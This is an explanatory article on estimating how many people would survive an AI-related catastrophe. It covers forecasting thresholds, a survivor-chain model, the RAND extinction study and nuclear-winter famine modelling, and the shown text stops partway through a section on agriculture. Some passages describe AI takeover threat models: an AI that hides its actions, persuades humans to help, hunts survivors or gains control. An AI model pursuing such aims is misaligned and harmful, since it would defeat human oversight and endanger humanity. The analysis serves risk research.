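# How many people would survive an AI catastrophe: estimating population collapse, famine and resource loss

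## What a survivor estimate measures

A survivor estimate is the estimated number of people alive at a stated time after a catastrophe, given stated assumptions. It does not measure how likely the catastrophe is. Researchers have long made such estimates for nuclear war and pandemics. Artificial intelligence (AI) adds new ways for a catastrophe to begin. AI systems could help start a war between states, help someone build a pathogen, fight humans on their own initiative, or run industries that take over the land and energy people need to live.

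Public debate about AI catastrophe rarely addresses how many people would survive. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes the insiders' shorthand "p(doom)" as a best guess at the probability that AI causes "an existential catastrophe or doomsday scenario". That phrase covers human extinction and, on many readings, a world where billions of people are alive but have permanently lost any say over their future. Two people who both put p(doom) at 10% could therefore disagree about almost everything that would happen to the population.

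### Extinction, collapse and takeover

Of the claims "AI kills us all", "civilization collapses" and "humans lose control", only the first specifies how many people survive, which is zero. Civilizational collapse means that nearly all the world's systems for food, water, power and government fail together and stay down for months or longer. Billions might die in a collapse, but the term doesn't specify how many. Humans would lose control in an AI takeover, in which AI systems acting against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. A bloodless takeover would not immediately change the world's population.

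These outcomes can lead to one another, which is probably why people confuse them. Luisa Rodriguez, in research for the Forethought Foundation, distinguishes collapse from extinction. She assumes a collapse, which leaves some people alive, and asks whether it would fairly directly lead to human extinction. She doesn't address how likely the original catastrophe was or whether the survivors' technology would stagnate forever.

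How many people can then go on living depends on carrying capacity, the number of people an environment can feed indefinitely with a given technology and social order. WNOZ's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*, a German news report, cites experts who say the Earth could feed the 10.3 billion people the United Nations projects for the 2080s, but only under optimal conditions, not present ones. Frank Swiaczny, of Germany's Federal Institute for Population Research, adds in the same report that production and consumption matter more than population numbers alone, since the richest tenth of humanity accounts for about half of resource use. The Earth therefore has no single carrying capacity. A collapse could reduce it severely even if farmland were undamaged, because the fertilizer, diesel and markets that made the land productive would be gone.

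### From percentages to people

Any conversion needs a starting population. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects 8.2 billion people for July 2026. JIRCAS's *The Changing Global Population Landscape* (2026), from a Japanese agricultural research centre, gives about 8.3 billion for the same month. Census data from some countries are several years old, and a gap of about 1% is trivial compared with the other uncertainties. The usual thresholds, calculated from 8.2 billion, are as follows.

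| Threshold | Dead | Alive | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% dead | 820 million | 7.38 billion | Global catastrophe |
| 95% dead | 7.79 billion | 410 million | Near extinction |
| 99.99% dead | 8.199 billion | 820,000 | None in general use |
| Fewer than 5,000 alive | More than 99.9999% | Under 5,000 | Extinction, in some forecasting tournaments |
| None alive | 8.2 billion | 0 | Extinction |

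Forecasters commonly use the 10% threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a 2026 survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a proven record of good predictions). Under its definition, an event is a global catastrophe if more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period are dead by the end of it. The five-year limit matters as much as the 10% threshold. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander doubts that anything in recorded history would clearly qualify. He estimates that the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's population, but over decades.

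The same survey also uses a much lower threshold for a "harm event", in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. A global catastrophe involves about sixteen million times as many deaths as that minimum, and a harm event need not involve any deaths if the damage is large enough. Forecasts for the two differ enormously, as they should, so a probability of "AI disaster" means little unless the threshold is given with it.

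Small changes in wording also change the threshold. Questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, concern a fall in the total population of at least 10% within five years, so births during those years count. Census Bureau figures show the world population rising from 8 billion in 2023 to 8.2 billion in mid-2026, or roughly 65 million a year. If births and ordinary deaths continued as usual, about 1.1 billion extra deaths over five years would reduce the total by a tenth. The Institute counts deaths among people who were already alive, so 820 million would be enough.

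Metaculus has a further category, near extinction, for a global catastrophe that also cuts the population by at least 95% within 25 years. The name is rather misleading, because a 95% cut would leave 410 million people, more than the United States has now (about 343 million, according to the Census Bureau). The survivors might live very badly, and their numbers might still be falling, but a species that large is not nearly extinct in any biological sense.

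Extinction usually means the death of every human, but in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, it meant a population below 5,000, or about one person in every 1.6 million now alive. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the Institute's research director explains that the tournament split existential catastrophe into extinction risk and catastrophic risk, with the latter defined by the death of 10% of humanity. The catastrophe threshold is therefore 7.38 billion survivors and the extinction threshold is 5,000, so a forecaster who answers both questions has given no view on whether a typical catastrophe leaves six billion people or six million.

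Jhrosenberg, in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, describes a forecasting project that set a threshold inside the gap. It counted a collapse as unrecoverable if the population stayed below 1 million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. One million people is 99.988% below today's total, close to the 99.99% row of the table. The duration makes the test so demanding, and whether the test picks out the right disasters is disputed.

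Alexander thinks the last few thousand people would be hard to kill mostly because of where they would be. People in bunkers and on remote islands would survive the blasts of a nuclear war and probably the nuclear winter after it, and even the worst pandemic might miss an isolated island or an uncontacted tribe in the Amazon. Participants in the tournament nonetheless gave AI the highest extinction risk of any cause, and he suggests that this may be because an AI, unlike a virus, can deliberately hunt down survivors.

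### Four families of scenario

That difference is a good reason to sort AI catastrophes by what is left afterwards. The features of the aftermath that most affect the number of survivors are whether an adversary remains and whether the environment recovers. An adversary can kill people who would otherwise have survived, or keep them off good land. Environmental damage lowers carrying capacity until the environment recovers.

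The most familiar family of scenarios is war or terrorism among humans, with AI as the trigger or the tool. A warning system might falsely report an attack, or a language model might help a small group turn a virus into a weapon. Human enemies may keep fighting, but they also need food and fuel, and no AI is systematically hunting survivors. The environment usually recovers, since soot falls out of the sky over some years and epidemics run out of people to infect. An engineered organism that settled in the soil and attacked crops would be an exception. Existing models of nuclear winter and pandemics apply to these scenarios with little change.

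The next case is a failed bid for power, in which AI systems attack, many people die and humans win. If the victory is complete, no adversary remains, but software copies easily and survivors may have trouble confirming that they have destroyed every copy. The environment recovers about as well as after a war among humans. The defence could itself do great harm, however. If the only way to stop the attackers is to shut down data centres, communications and electricity grids, the defenders also shut down the pumps, refrigerators and payment systems that bring food to cities, which causes part of the famine.

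After a successful takeover, the AI remains in control, so the number of survivors depends on whether it feeds people, ignores them or kills them. Ecological recovery helps less than it would in other catastrophes, because people cannot use healthy farmland if the AI keeps them away from it. If the AI chose to supply people, far more of them might survive than a ruined landscape could support.

In the remaining family of scenarios, AI-run industry crowds people out. Factories, power plants and computing facilities multiply until they use up the land, energy and habitable conditions that people depend on. This can happen without an attack, and the catastrophe may have no clear date. Humans might own the firms, at least at first. The industry remains a competitor, whether or not it is hostile, and the environment does not recover while the expansion continues.

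Alexander reaches a similar list in trying to explain why forecasters might think AI is much more likely to kill a tenth of humanity than all of it. He offers three possibilities: humans fight a war with AI and win; an AI without the agency to kill everyone causes a disaster, for instance by helping terrorists with a bioweapon; or AI defeats humans and lets them survive. These match the failed bid, the war among humans and the takeover. He doesn't include crowding out, perhaps because it happens slowly and the question covered deaths in a five-year window. A real catastrophe could also move from one family to another. A failed bid might set off a nuclear war between states that blame each other, and a successful takeover might well end in industrial expansion.

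### The estimate as a chain

The arithmetic starts from the population before the catastrophe, N0, which is 8.2 billion. The first step removes the people who die at once:

N1 = N0(1 − d)

Here d is the share of the population that dies from the attack, the blast or the infection itself, before hunger has had time to matter. The second step is famine:

N2 = min(N1, s × F × N0)

F is food output after the catastrophe, as a share of what today's population needs. F × N0 is therefore the number of people that food could keep alive if all of it reached them. Some is always lost to spoilage, hoarding, theft, use as animal feed or a lack of trucks, so s is the share that reaches survivors. The "min" takes the smaller of two numbers, because the people who live through the famine cannot outnumber those the food can support or those still alive when the famine begins.

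After that, the population moves toward K, the carrying capacity under the new conditions. It can grow if N2 is below K. If N2 is above K, the population is in overshoot, meaning it is living on stocks that are running down, and it has to shrink unless people can raise K.

This example assumes d = 20%, F = 40%, s = 50% and K = 500 million, values chosen for easy arithmetic and not drawn from any study. The first 1.64 billion deaths leave 6.56 billion people alive. The food that reaches them can support 0.5 × 0.4 × 8.2 billion, or 1.64 billion people, so another 4.92 billion die in the famine. The population then gradually falls toward 500 million, a further drop of 1.14 billion, through some mix of early deaths and fewer births. The number of survivors is therefore 6.56 billion after a month, 1.64 billion after the famine and about 500 million after several decades.

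Famine kills three times as many people as the attack does in this case. With F and s fixed, N2 is 1.64 billion for any attack that kills up to 80% of humanity, because food is the tighter limit throughout that range. N2 depends heavily on distribution. If all the food reached survivors (s = 100%), 3.28 billion people would survive the famine on the same harvest.

The choice of K determines whether the scenario counts as near extinction. A final population of 500 million is a 94% fall, just short of the 95% threshold. If the assumed K were 400 million, the same scenario would cross that threshold, provided the population fell that far within 25 years.

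Two simplifications in the chain affect these results. It treats its inputs as independent, but an attack that kills a fifth of humanity also kills farmers, drivers and engineers, so a larger d should lower both F and s, and d would then no longer appear irrelevant. The "min" also assumes that each person is either fully fed or dead, whereas real populations cut rations and eat through their stores, which delays deaths and may prevent some of them.

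A larger omission is that the chain has no term for an adversary. That is tolerable for a war among humans or a failed bid for power. For a takeover, the analyst has to add the deaths the AI causes later, or the food it supplies. For a crowding-out scenario, K has to fall each year as the industry grows.

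## Estimating deaths from the first attack or disaster

The first input in the chain is d, the share of humanity killed before famine sets in. For most hazards it is the product of two numbers:

d = r × l

Here r is reach, the share of the population exposed to the hazard, and l is lethality, the share of exposed people who die. Their product is the share of the population that dies. A disease that infects a tenth of humanity and kills everyone it infects has the same death toll as one that infects everyone and kills a tenth of them.

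The influenza pandemic of 1918–19 infected about a third of the world's population and killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people, according to *How effective were Australian Quarantine Stations in mitigating transmission aboard ships*. The world then had roughly 1.8 billion people, so the disease killed about 8% to 17% of those infected and about 3% to 6% of the whole population (d). Because of misdiagnosis and missing records, the death toll is uncertain by a factor of two even a century later, and estimates for attacks that have never happened are unlikely to be more precise.

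### Why the last fraction of a percent is the hardest

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American think tank RAND, points out that if a pathogen reached everyone on Earth and killed 99.99% of them, more than 800,000 people would still be alive. That is over 160 times the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's extinction threshold of 5,000.

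Reaching every person is a bigger assumption than it looks. Some people live in remote places, and others will cut themselves off once they hear what is coming. If u is the share of people who are never exposed, then:

Survivors = N0 × [u + (1 − u) × (1 − l)]

In the brackets, u is the share of people the hazard never reached, and the rest is the share who were exposed and lived. When people avoid the hazard by isolating themselves, u is the share who isolate times the share of those whose isolation holds. If 5% of humanity isolates and one attempt in five succeeds, u is 1%.

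| Never exposed (u) | 90% lethal | 99% lethal | 99.99% lethal | 100% lethal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 820 million | 82 million | 820,000 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 827 million | 90 million | 9.0 million | 8.2 million |
| 1% | 894 million | 163 million | 82.8 million | 82 million |
| 10% | 1.56 billion | 894 million | 821 million | 820 million |

At very high lethality, the number of survivors depends almost entirely on how many people are isolated. If 1% of people are out of reach, raising lethality among the rest from 99.99% to 100% kills only about 812,000 more people and leaves 82 million alive.

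Reducing the population from 8.2 billion to 5,000 would be difficult because it requires cutting it tenfold a little over six times. An attack that killed 90% of humanity would be far worse than anything in recorded history, but it would cut the population tenfold only once.

Simple estimates often assume uniform exposure, meaning that everyone runs the same risk. This assumption causes large errors when an attack kills nearly everyone. For example, an attack might kill everyone it reaches but miss 1% of the world's people. If it misses people at random and is repeated, 82 million people survive the first attack, 820,000 the second, 8,200 the third, 82 the fourth and, on average, fewer than one the fifth. If it misses the same people every time, because they live on remote islands or in Arctic villages, 82 million people survive all five attacks. The real result is presumably somewhere in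 between, since different weapons miss different people and survivors can move.

### What happened to isolated places in 1918

Exposure to the 1918 influenza was very uneven. McLeod, Baker and colleagues (2008) reviewed deaths in 11 island jurisdictions in *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic*. Four appear to have delayed the disease or kept it out with strict maritime quarantine, and they had lower excess death rates than the others. *Back to the Future*, a review of lessons from the pandemic, highlights the difference between American Samoa, where the governor imposed a strict quarantine, and neighbouring Western Samoa. *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories* reports that Western Samoa lost 19–22% of its population, and that Fiji's remote Lau and Yasawa islands are the only known part of the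 Pacific that seems to have avoided the pandemic altogether.

Isolation often failed, though. *Back to the Future* recounts that most countries that quarantined ships either acted too late or let in infected people who had no symptoms yet. Alaska's government knew about the threat in early October 1918, and influenza was spreading there by the end of the month. *Role of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions during 1918–1920 Influenza Pandemic, Alaska, USA* describes how authorities at Cape Nome lifted a quarantine early because a health officer saw no symptoms among steamship passengers, and the community's first death followed.

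Geography alone is not enough to estimate u. About 10% of people live on islands, according to *Scientists’ warning*, a paper on island biodiversity, but that figure includes crowded, well-connected places such as Java and Great Britain. Even in the Pacific, commercial airlines reached every country and territory except Tokelau and the Pitcairn Islands by 2009. Isolation still has some effect, however. *Persistence in Epidemic Metapopulations*, a study of four childhood infections, found that the infections were roughly twice as likely to die out in island countries as elsewhere, other things being equal.

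Isolation can also raise lethality by making a population "unusually vulnerable once the isolation is breached", a phrase that *The emergence of a suburban penalty during the 1918/19 influenza pandemic* quotes from earlier work. Reach and lethality are therefore not independent, so an analyst should multiply them within each group of people before adding the results.

Suppose 90% of people live in connected places, where reach is 100% and lethality is 50%. The other 10% live in isolated places, where reach is 20% and lethality is 80%. The correct share of people killed, d, is 0.9 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 46.6%. Multiplying the population-wide averages (92% reach and 53% lethality) gives 48.8%, which overstates the deaths by about 177 million.

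### The RAND study

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in May 2025. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. One convincing counterexample would refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one would be much weaker evidence for it, since the team might have missed a scenario.

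Vermeer explains that the team asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would want to. They excluded disasters that left any survivors, however many people died. They then examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change.

Vermeer and colleagues found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI fired every warhead in the world, Vermeer writes, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave some people alive. People live too far apart for the weapons to hit everyone directly, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* likewise treats nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk but not an existential one. Many of the deaths might come from famine after the war, which is counted in the next step.

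The team was less sure about pathogens. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes their conclusion that they could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk but "cannot rule out the possibility". They thought near-total lethality was probably achievable. The main obstacle was that communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would then have to find some way of killing them. In the table above, the attacker could reach the right-hand column but would struggle to reach the top row.

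The researchers' most alarming conclusion concerned global warming. They found that an AI that only sped up ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, since people could move to new habitats, even at the poles. However, The Sociable quotes them as calling deliberate warming on a far greater scale "a true extinction threat" and saying it could falsify their hypothesis. They added that it was unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing it.

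The model of reach helps explain this verdict, because u falls to zero if the whole planet becomes uninhabitable and even a remote island offers no protection. But the planet would take time to heat up, and many people would probably die as harvests failed and carrying capacity fell. Counting all the deaths in d would treat a slow disaster as a sudden one.

The three verdicts give an analyst little help in choosing d because they concern the difference between killing nearly everyone and killing everyone. A nuclear war could kill 5% of humanity or 60%, and either outcome would be consistent with the RAND verdict.

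The researchers also considered a capable adversary using several methods together, in which case no single one would need to be so lethal. Combining methods helps the attacker more if people who survive one are likely to be killed by another. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on which regions could best withstand nuclear war, pandemics, large cyberattacks and several other hazards. Geographic isolation was one of the most common protective factors, and Australia was resilient to the widest range of hazards, but the review found no place resilient to all of them. A combined attack could therefore leave a much smaller u than any one method alone.

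### Four capabilities an AI would need

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it had four capabilities:

- It would need to have extinction as an objective.
- It would need control over the physical systems that create the threat.
- It would need to persuade humans to help, and to hide its actions for long enough to succeed.
- It would need to keep running without human maintainers, because finishing off the survivors would take further action after society had collapsed.

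Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. Estimating a probability for each capability and multiplying them would be a mistake if the same technical advances supplied several of them at once.

The most contested requirement is that the AI be able to run without humans. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, includes an optimistic chain that relies on this requirement. It assumes that superintelligence will arrive before AI can maintain itself, so a powerful AI would still depend on human infrastructure. If civilization collapsed, the AI would stop working too, and some humans would survive. The RAND researchers make a similar point about present systems, whose infrastructure would almost certainly shut down if enough people died. But the optimistic argument depends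 on the order in which the technologies arrive, and an AI that still needed human workers would have a reason to delay an attack until it didn't.

These are requirements for extinction, but a catastrophe that leaves survivors requires much less. In a war or terrorist attack started by humans, for instance, the AI needs no objective of its own. An AI that lacked all four capabilities might still contribute to a d of 20%.

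*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets a similarly high standard for claims about extinction, requiring a separate argument for each step from the initial harm to the final outcome, including why intervention, adaptation and biological survival would all fail. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review, *Extinction of the Human Species*, sets a slightly lower bar for the attack itself. A catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually all humans across the range of environments they inhabit, and leave the rest unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. The first attack could therefore leave some survivors and still lead to extinction if they were too few or too scattered to recover.

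### The Existential Risk Observatory's reply

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risks, published a critical reply the following month. It mainly objected that the RAND study looked for ways to kill everyone directly, when an AI would only need to take control, and conquerors seldom kill all their subjects. Its example was the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the Dutch population of 9 million, and led the Netherlands to surrender. The Observatory argued that once in control, an AI could cause extinction, if it wanted to, by any means and over any length of time.

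The Observatory also objects that a future AI would have no reason to confine itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and warming, and that three researchers cannot predict what something vastly more intelligent would do. This is a fair criticism of any general claim that AI could not cause extinction. It does less to weaken the narrower finding on nuclear weapons, which rests on physical limits that are the same whoever fires the weapons.

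Applying the Rotterdam ratio to today's world population gives about 1 million deaths, or a d of 0.013%. But one surrender is a poor basis for a forecast. Britain kept fighting even though the Blitz killed more than 40,000 British civilians. An AI might need far more violence than the Rotterdam example implies, or none if it gained control by persuading people and making them dependent on it.

The argument about time is stronger. The RAND researchers did allow for follow-up actions, but the main obstacle they saw to a pathogen attack was that threatened communities would isolate themselves. People may not be able to do that if an AI controls transport and communications. Dispersal also protects people mainly by giving them more time, which helps much less against an opponent that can continue for centuries.

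The reply depends on the AI gaining control, keeping it and wanting humans dead, and RAND deliberately left questions of motive out of its study. Whether AI could gain control is also disputed. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concludes that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, but Axios also notes recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. A separate RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), addresses loss of control.

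For a survivor estimate, much of this disagreement is about when people die. A takeover like the one the Observatory describes could have a d close to zero and still end in extinction, so a low d is reassuring only if humans remain free afterwards.

### First deaths in the running case

In the illustrative case, 20% of people die (d = 20%) and 6.56 billion survive. That death rate is twice the threshold for a global catastrophe and roughly four to seven times the share of humanity that died in the 1918–19 pandemic. If d were 10%, 7.38 billion people would survive, and if it were 30%, 5.74 billion would.

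Very different events could each kill 20% of humanity. A hazard might reach a quarter of the population and kill 80% of those exposed, leaving 410 million survivors among them and 6.15 billion people who were never exposed. Or it might reach everyone and kill one person in five. The first hazard could leave whole regions with their workforce unharmed, while the second would kill a fifth of workers almost everywhere.

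## Estimating famine when sunlight, power or trade fails

In the illustrative case, 6.56 billion people survive the first attack, and how many of them stay alive depends on the food supply over the next year or two. A famine model starts with a physical shock, such as smoke in the upper atmosphere or a failed electricity grid, that changes the weather over farmland or cuts off fertilizer, fuel and irrigation. The modeller estimates the effect on crop yields, converts the harvest into calories per person, and then converts the calorie shortfall into deaths. An error at any stage carries through to the death toll, and the final stage depends at least as much on how people share food as on biology.

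### From soot to deaths

The best-known calculation of this kind concerns nuclear winter, the cold and darkness that would follow if soot from burning cities blocked sunlight for years. Lili Xia of Rutgers University and her colleagues published it in *Nature Food* in 2022. They modelled six amounts of soot, from 5 million to 150 million tonnes, reaching the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. Rain washes out soot lower in the atmosphere within days or weeks. *Extinction of the Human Species* cites the study's main results, that more than 2 billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States.

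Xia's team first used a global climate model to simulate the soot's effects. The average temperature over cropland fell by up to 1.5°C in the smallest scenario and 14.8°C in the largest. At the height of the last Ice Age, the whole world was about 5°C cooler than now. The cooling in the simulations peaked within two years and lasted for more than ten.

The researchers then fed this weather into a crop model for maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat. In the scenario with the least soot, these crops yielded 7% fewer calories over the first five years, which would be a bigger drop than any since records began in 1961. The loss reached about 50% with 47 million tonnes of soot and about 90% with 150 million. Xia's team assumed that yields of all other crops would fall by the same percentage. Wild fish catches fell less, but fish supply too few calories to make up the loss.

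To estimate how much food people would have after each harvest, the team assumed that they would eat all stored food in the first year, leaving the second year dependent on new production, and that countries would stop all food trade. For the headline totals, the team also assumed that farmers would divert half the grain now fed to livestock to people and use the rest to keep some animals alive.

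The conversion into deaths is a division. Xia's team set the minimum for survival at 1,911 kilocalories per person per day. Within each country, food goes to as many people as it can support at that level, and everyone else gets nothing and starves by the end of the second year. A country of 100 million people that produces 955 kilocalories per person per day would therefore have 50 million survivors. For the world as a whole:

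Survivors = Σ min(Pᵢ, Cᵢ / 1,911)

Pᵢ is the population of country i, and Cᵢ is the number of kilocalories it produces per day. The formula applies the same "min" as the survivor chain to each country, then adds up the results.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Killed directly | Without food after two years | Share of people without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
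| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 | 250 | 97 million | 1.43 billion | 21% |
| 37 | 250 | 127 million | 2.08 billion | 31% |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.51 billion | 37% |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.34 billion | 80% |

The last column is based on the 6.7 billion people in the study, which used population and food data from 2010. The first five rows are all wars between India and Pakistan, so "more than 2 billion" applies only to the larger versions of that war. The smallest version's toll is about a tenth as large.

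Xia's team did not subtract the people killed by the bombs before sharing out the food, so adding the two death columns together would count some people twice. The all-or-nothing rule gives the most survivors that a country's food supply allows. If the country in the example shared its food equally, each of its 100 million people would get less than a resting body burns, and all of them would eventually die.

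The team listed factors they had left out. Greenhouses, hardier crop varieties and moving farming to warmer regions would save lives, while shortages of fuel and fertilizer, damage from extra ultraviolet light and the loss of pollinators would increase deaths. They used one climate model and one crop model, and ran every scenario above 5 million tonnes only once. For the smallest scenario, an earlier comparison of six crop models had found larger losses than theirs, so their crop model is probably not too pessimistic.

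### How much of the toll comes from closed borders

Suppose the world has two countries with 100 million people each. One grows enough food for 150 million and the other enough for 50 million. Trade lets everyone eat, but if it stops, 50 million people in the second country starve while the first has a surplus it cannot use.

The same thing happens in Xia's model even without a war. With normal harvests and no trade, countries could support only 94.8% of the population, which leaves about 350 million people without food. The smallest war scenario leaves fewer, 255 million, partly because it switches animal feed to human use. Much of the toll in that row therefore comes from the loss of trade. Xia's team calculated that if the world shared its food evenly, there would be enough for everyone to live and work normally after a 5-million-tonne war, even if farmers kept all their livestock.

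Sharing food could also prevent many deaths in the larger regional wars. Even with 47 million tonnes of soot, there would be enough food for everyone if people ate all the grain now used as feed, wasted nothing at home and distributed the food equally around the world. In the model, the same harvest can result in 2.5 billion deaths or none, so the estimate depends heavily on politics. Perfect sharing is unrealistic, since more than 700 million people were undernourished in 2020, when the world had plenty of food.

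At 150 million tonnes, there isn't enough food however people share it, because available calories fall by 77% worldwide. In 2010 the average person had 2,855 kilocalories a day available, of which households wasted about a fifth. These figures give roughly 520 kilocalories per person per day after the war, or 27% of the survival minimum, so F in the survivor chain is about 27%. Since 20% of people survive in the model, s is about 74%. The other quarter of the food is stuck in countries that have more than they need. Australia is the main example, because its wheat grows well in the model even after the largest war. Xia's team noted that Australia and New Zealand would probably receive an influx of refugees.

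That value of s is optimistic, since it assumes no hoarding, looting or broken transport within any country. The assumption of no trade is pessimistic by comparison, although trade could nearly stop. *Food Trade Disruption After Global Catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) used a network model of food trade and found that many countries would lose 50–100% of their imports after a severe loss of sunlight. Some of that loss would happen even if every government kept trade open, because harvests in Russia and the United States, both major exporters, would be among the worst hit, according to Xia's team.

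### The dispute over soot

All these results assume a certain amount of soot in the stratosphere, and scientists disagree sharply about how much a nuclear war would put there. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares the work of two groups. Mills and colleagues, from the National Center for Atmospheric Research, the University of Colorado and Rutgers, concluded in 2014 that a regional war would cause a global nuclear winter. Reisner and colleagues, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, concluded in 2018 that it would not. The groups disagreed about where the soot comes from and what kind of fire a bomb would start in a crowded city.

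The type of fire affects how high the soot rises. In a firestorm, many fires merge and the hot air rises in a single strong column that can carry soot above the rain. Sunlight then warms the dark soot, which makes it rise further. A fire that spreads along a front with the wind may burn just as much but leave most of its smoke low in the atmosphere.

In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner's team studied a war with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each. They modelled the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke before turning to the global climate. Their results seem to imply that only about 0.2 million of roughly 3.2 million tonnes of soot would reach the stratosphere. Xia's smallest scenario has the same number and size of weapons but puts 5 million tonnes in the stratosphere, about 25 times as much.

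Alan Robock, a co-author of Xia's study, and his colleagues objected that the Los Alamos simulation had too little fuel to burn and too much wind, left out the heat that clouds release as they form, and stopped too soon. In the *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos team answered the first point with new simulations over a range of fuel loads. They said their wind speed of 2.4 metres per second was too low to prevent a firestorm, and accepted that the heat from clouds needed more work. A later study, *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, simulated individual smoke plumes from the same war before passing the soot to a global climate model, so it didn't have to assume how high the soot rises.

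Real forest fires offer some evidence that soot rises and lingers once it is high enough. Xia's team pointed to huge fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20, whose smoke rose into the stratosphere, warmed in the sun and circled the world for months, as the team's model predicts. But those fires put at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, 1/250th of the amount in the smallest war scenario. They are much weaker evidence about how much soot a burning city would send up.

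In 2021 the US Congress asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine to review the question. Their report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), does not back either side. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not link any war scenario to an outcome. It found the greatest uncertainty in the first step of the calculation, the fires and their emissions, and in the last, how people and economies would respond. Modern cities contain different materials from those that burned in the Second World War, for example, and researchers know little about how rubble burns compared with standing buildings. The committee recommended a series of projects in which different groups run their models on the same inputs, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

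The committee also proposed smaller baseline wars for future research, the largest with 2,000 warheads, compared with 4,400 weapons in Xia's largest war. The trade publication Exchange Monitor, in *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, reported that the committee wanted less focus on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes".

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, explains that studies largely agree the world would cool substantially if a large amount of soot got high enough, but disagree about whether that much soot would get there. Ross sides with the university scientists over the weapons laboratories, which he argues have an institutional interest in playing down nuclear winter because it would make a first strike look suicidal. He may be right about that interest, but that doesn't establish how high the soot would rise.

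For a survivor estimate, Xia's table is best read as a conversion from soot to hunger. An analyst who accepts the Los Alamos result for the smallest war should expect no global famine from darkness in that case. Applying that result to a war between Russia and the United States is riskier. Dividing 150 million tonnes of soot by the same factor of 25 would leave 6 million, and the death toll would drop from billions to a few hundred million. But the factor may be quite different for larger weapons and cities with more to burn, since a true firestorm would send up a larger share of its soot.

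Ross reports that a United Nations panel on the effects of nuclear war is due to publish its study in 2027, and that the ANFOSa project in Austria is modelling food insecurity after a nuclear war. ANFOSa uses several models together, which would address one of the main weaknesses of Xia's study.

### Losing power but keeping sunlight

Crops can also fail when sunlight is normal. Modern farms depend on factories for fertilizer and pesticides, on refineries for diesel and often on electric pumps for water. Electricity grids around the world could fail because of coordinated cyberattacks, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, a severe solar storm or a pandemic that kept key workers at home. If AI systems tried and failed to seize power, the defenders might shut down the grids themselves during the attempt.

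Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, estimated what would happen to corn, rice, soybeans and wheat, which supply 57% of the calories people eat. They divided the world's farmland into small cells and fitted a statistical model that relates today's yields to nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil. In simplified form:

ln(expected yield) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

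Each x is an input or a local condition, and its β measures its effect. Because the left side is a logarithm, the effects multiply. If losing irrigation cuts a yield by 40% and losing machinery cuts it by 30%, losing both leaves 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, of the original yield. The researchers fitted the model to present conditions, then changed the inputs to what farmers would have after a catastrophe.

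In the first year, farmers can still draw on stocks of fuel, fertilizer and pesticides. Moersdorf and colleagues estimated that the world holds 147 million tonnes of diesel above ground (measured as oil equivalent), while farming uses about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year. Tractors could run for about a year if farmers got priority for the diesel. Nitrogen fertilizer is scarcer, with a surplus of only about 12% of annual use, and the researchers assumed a similar share for pesticides. Electric irrigation stops at once. People slaughter most livestock for food but keep one head of cattle for every five hectares to pull ploughs, and these cattle also provide the only manure.

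From the second year, there is no fuel, factory-made fertilizer or pesticide left.

| Crop | Yield loss in year one | Yield loss once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

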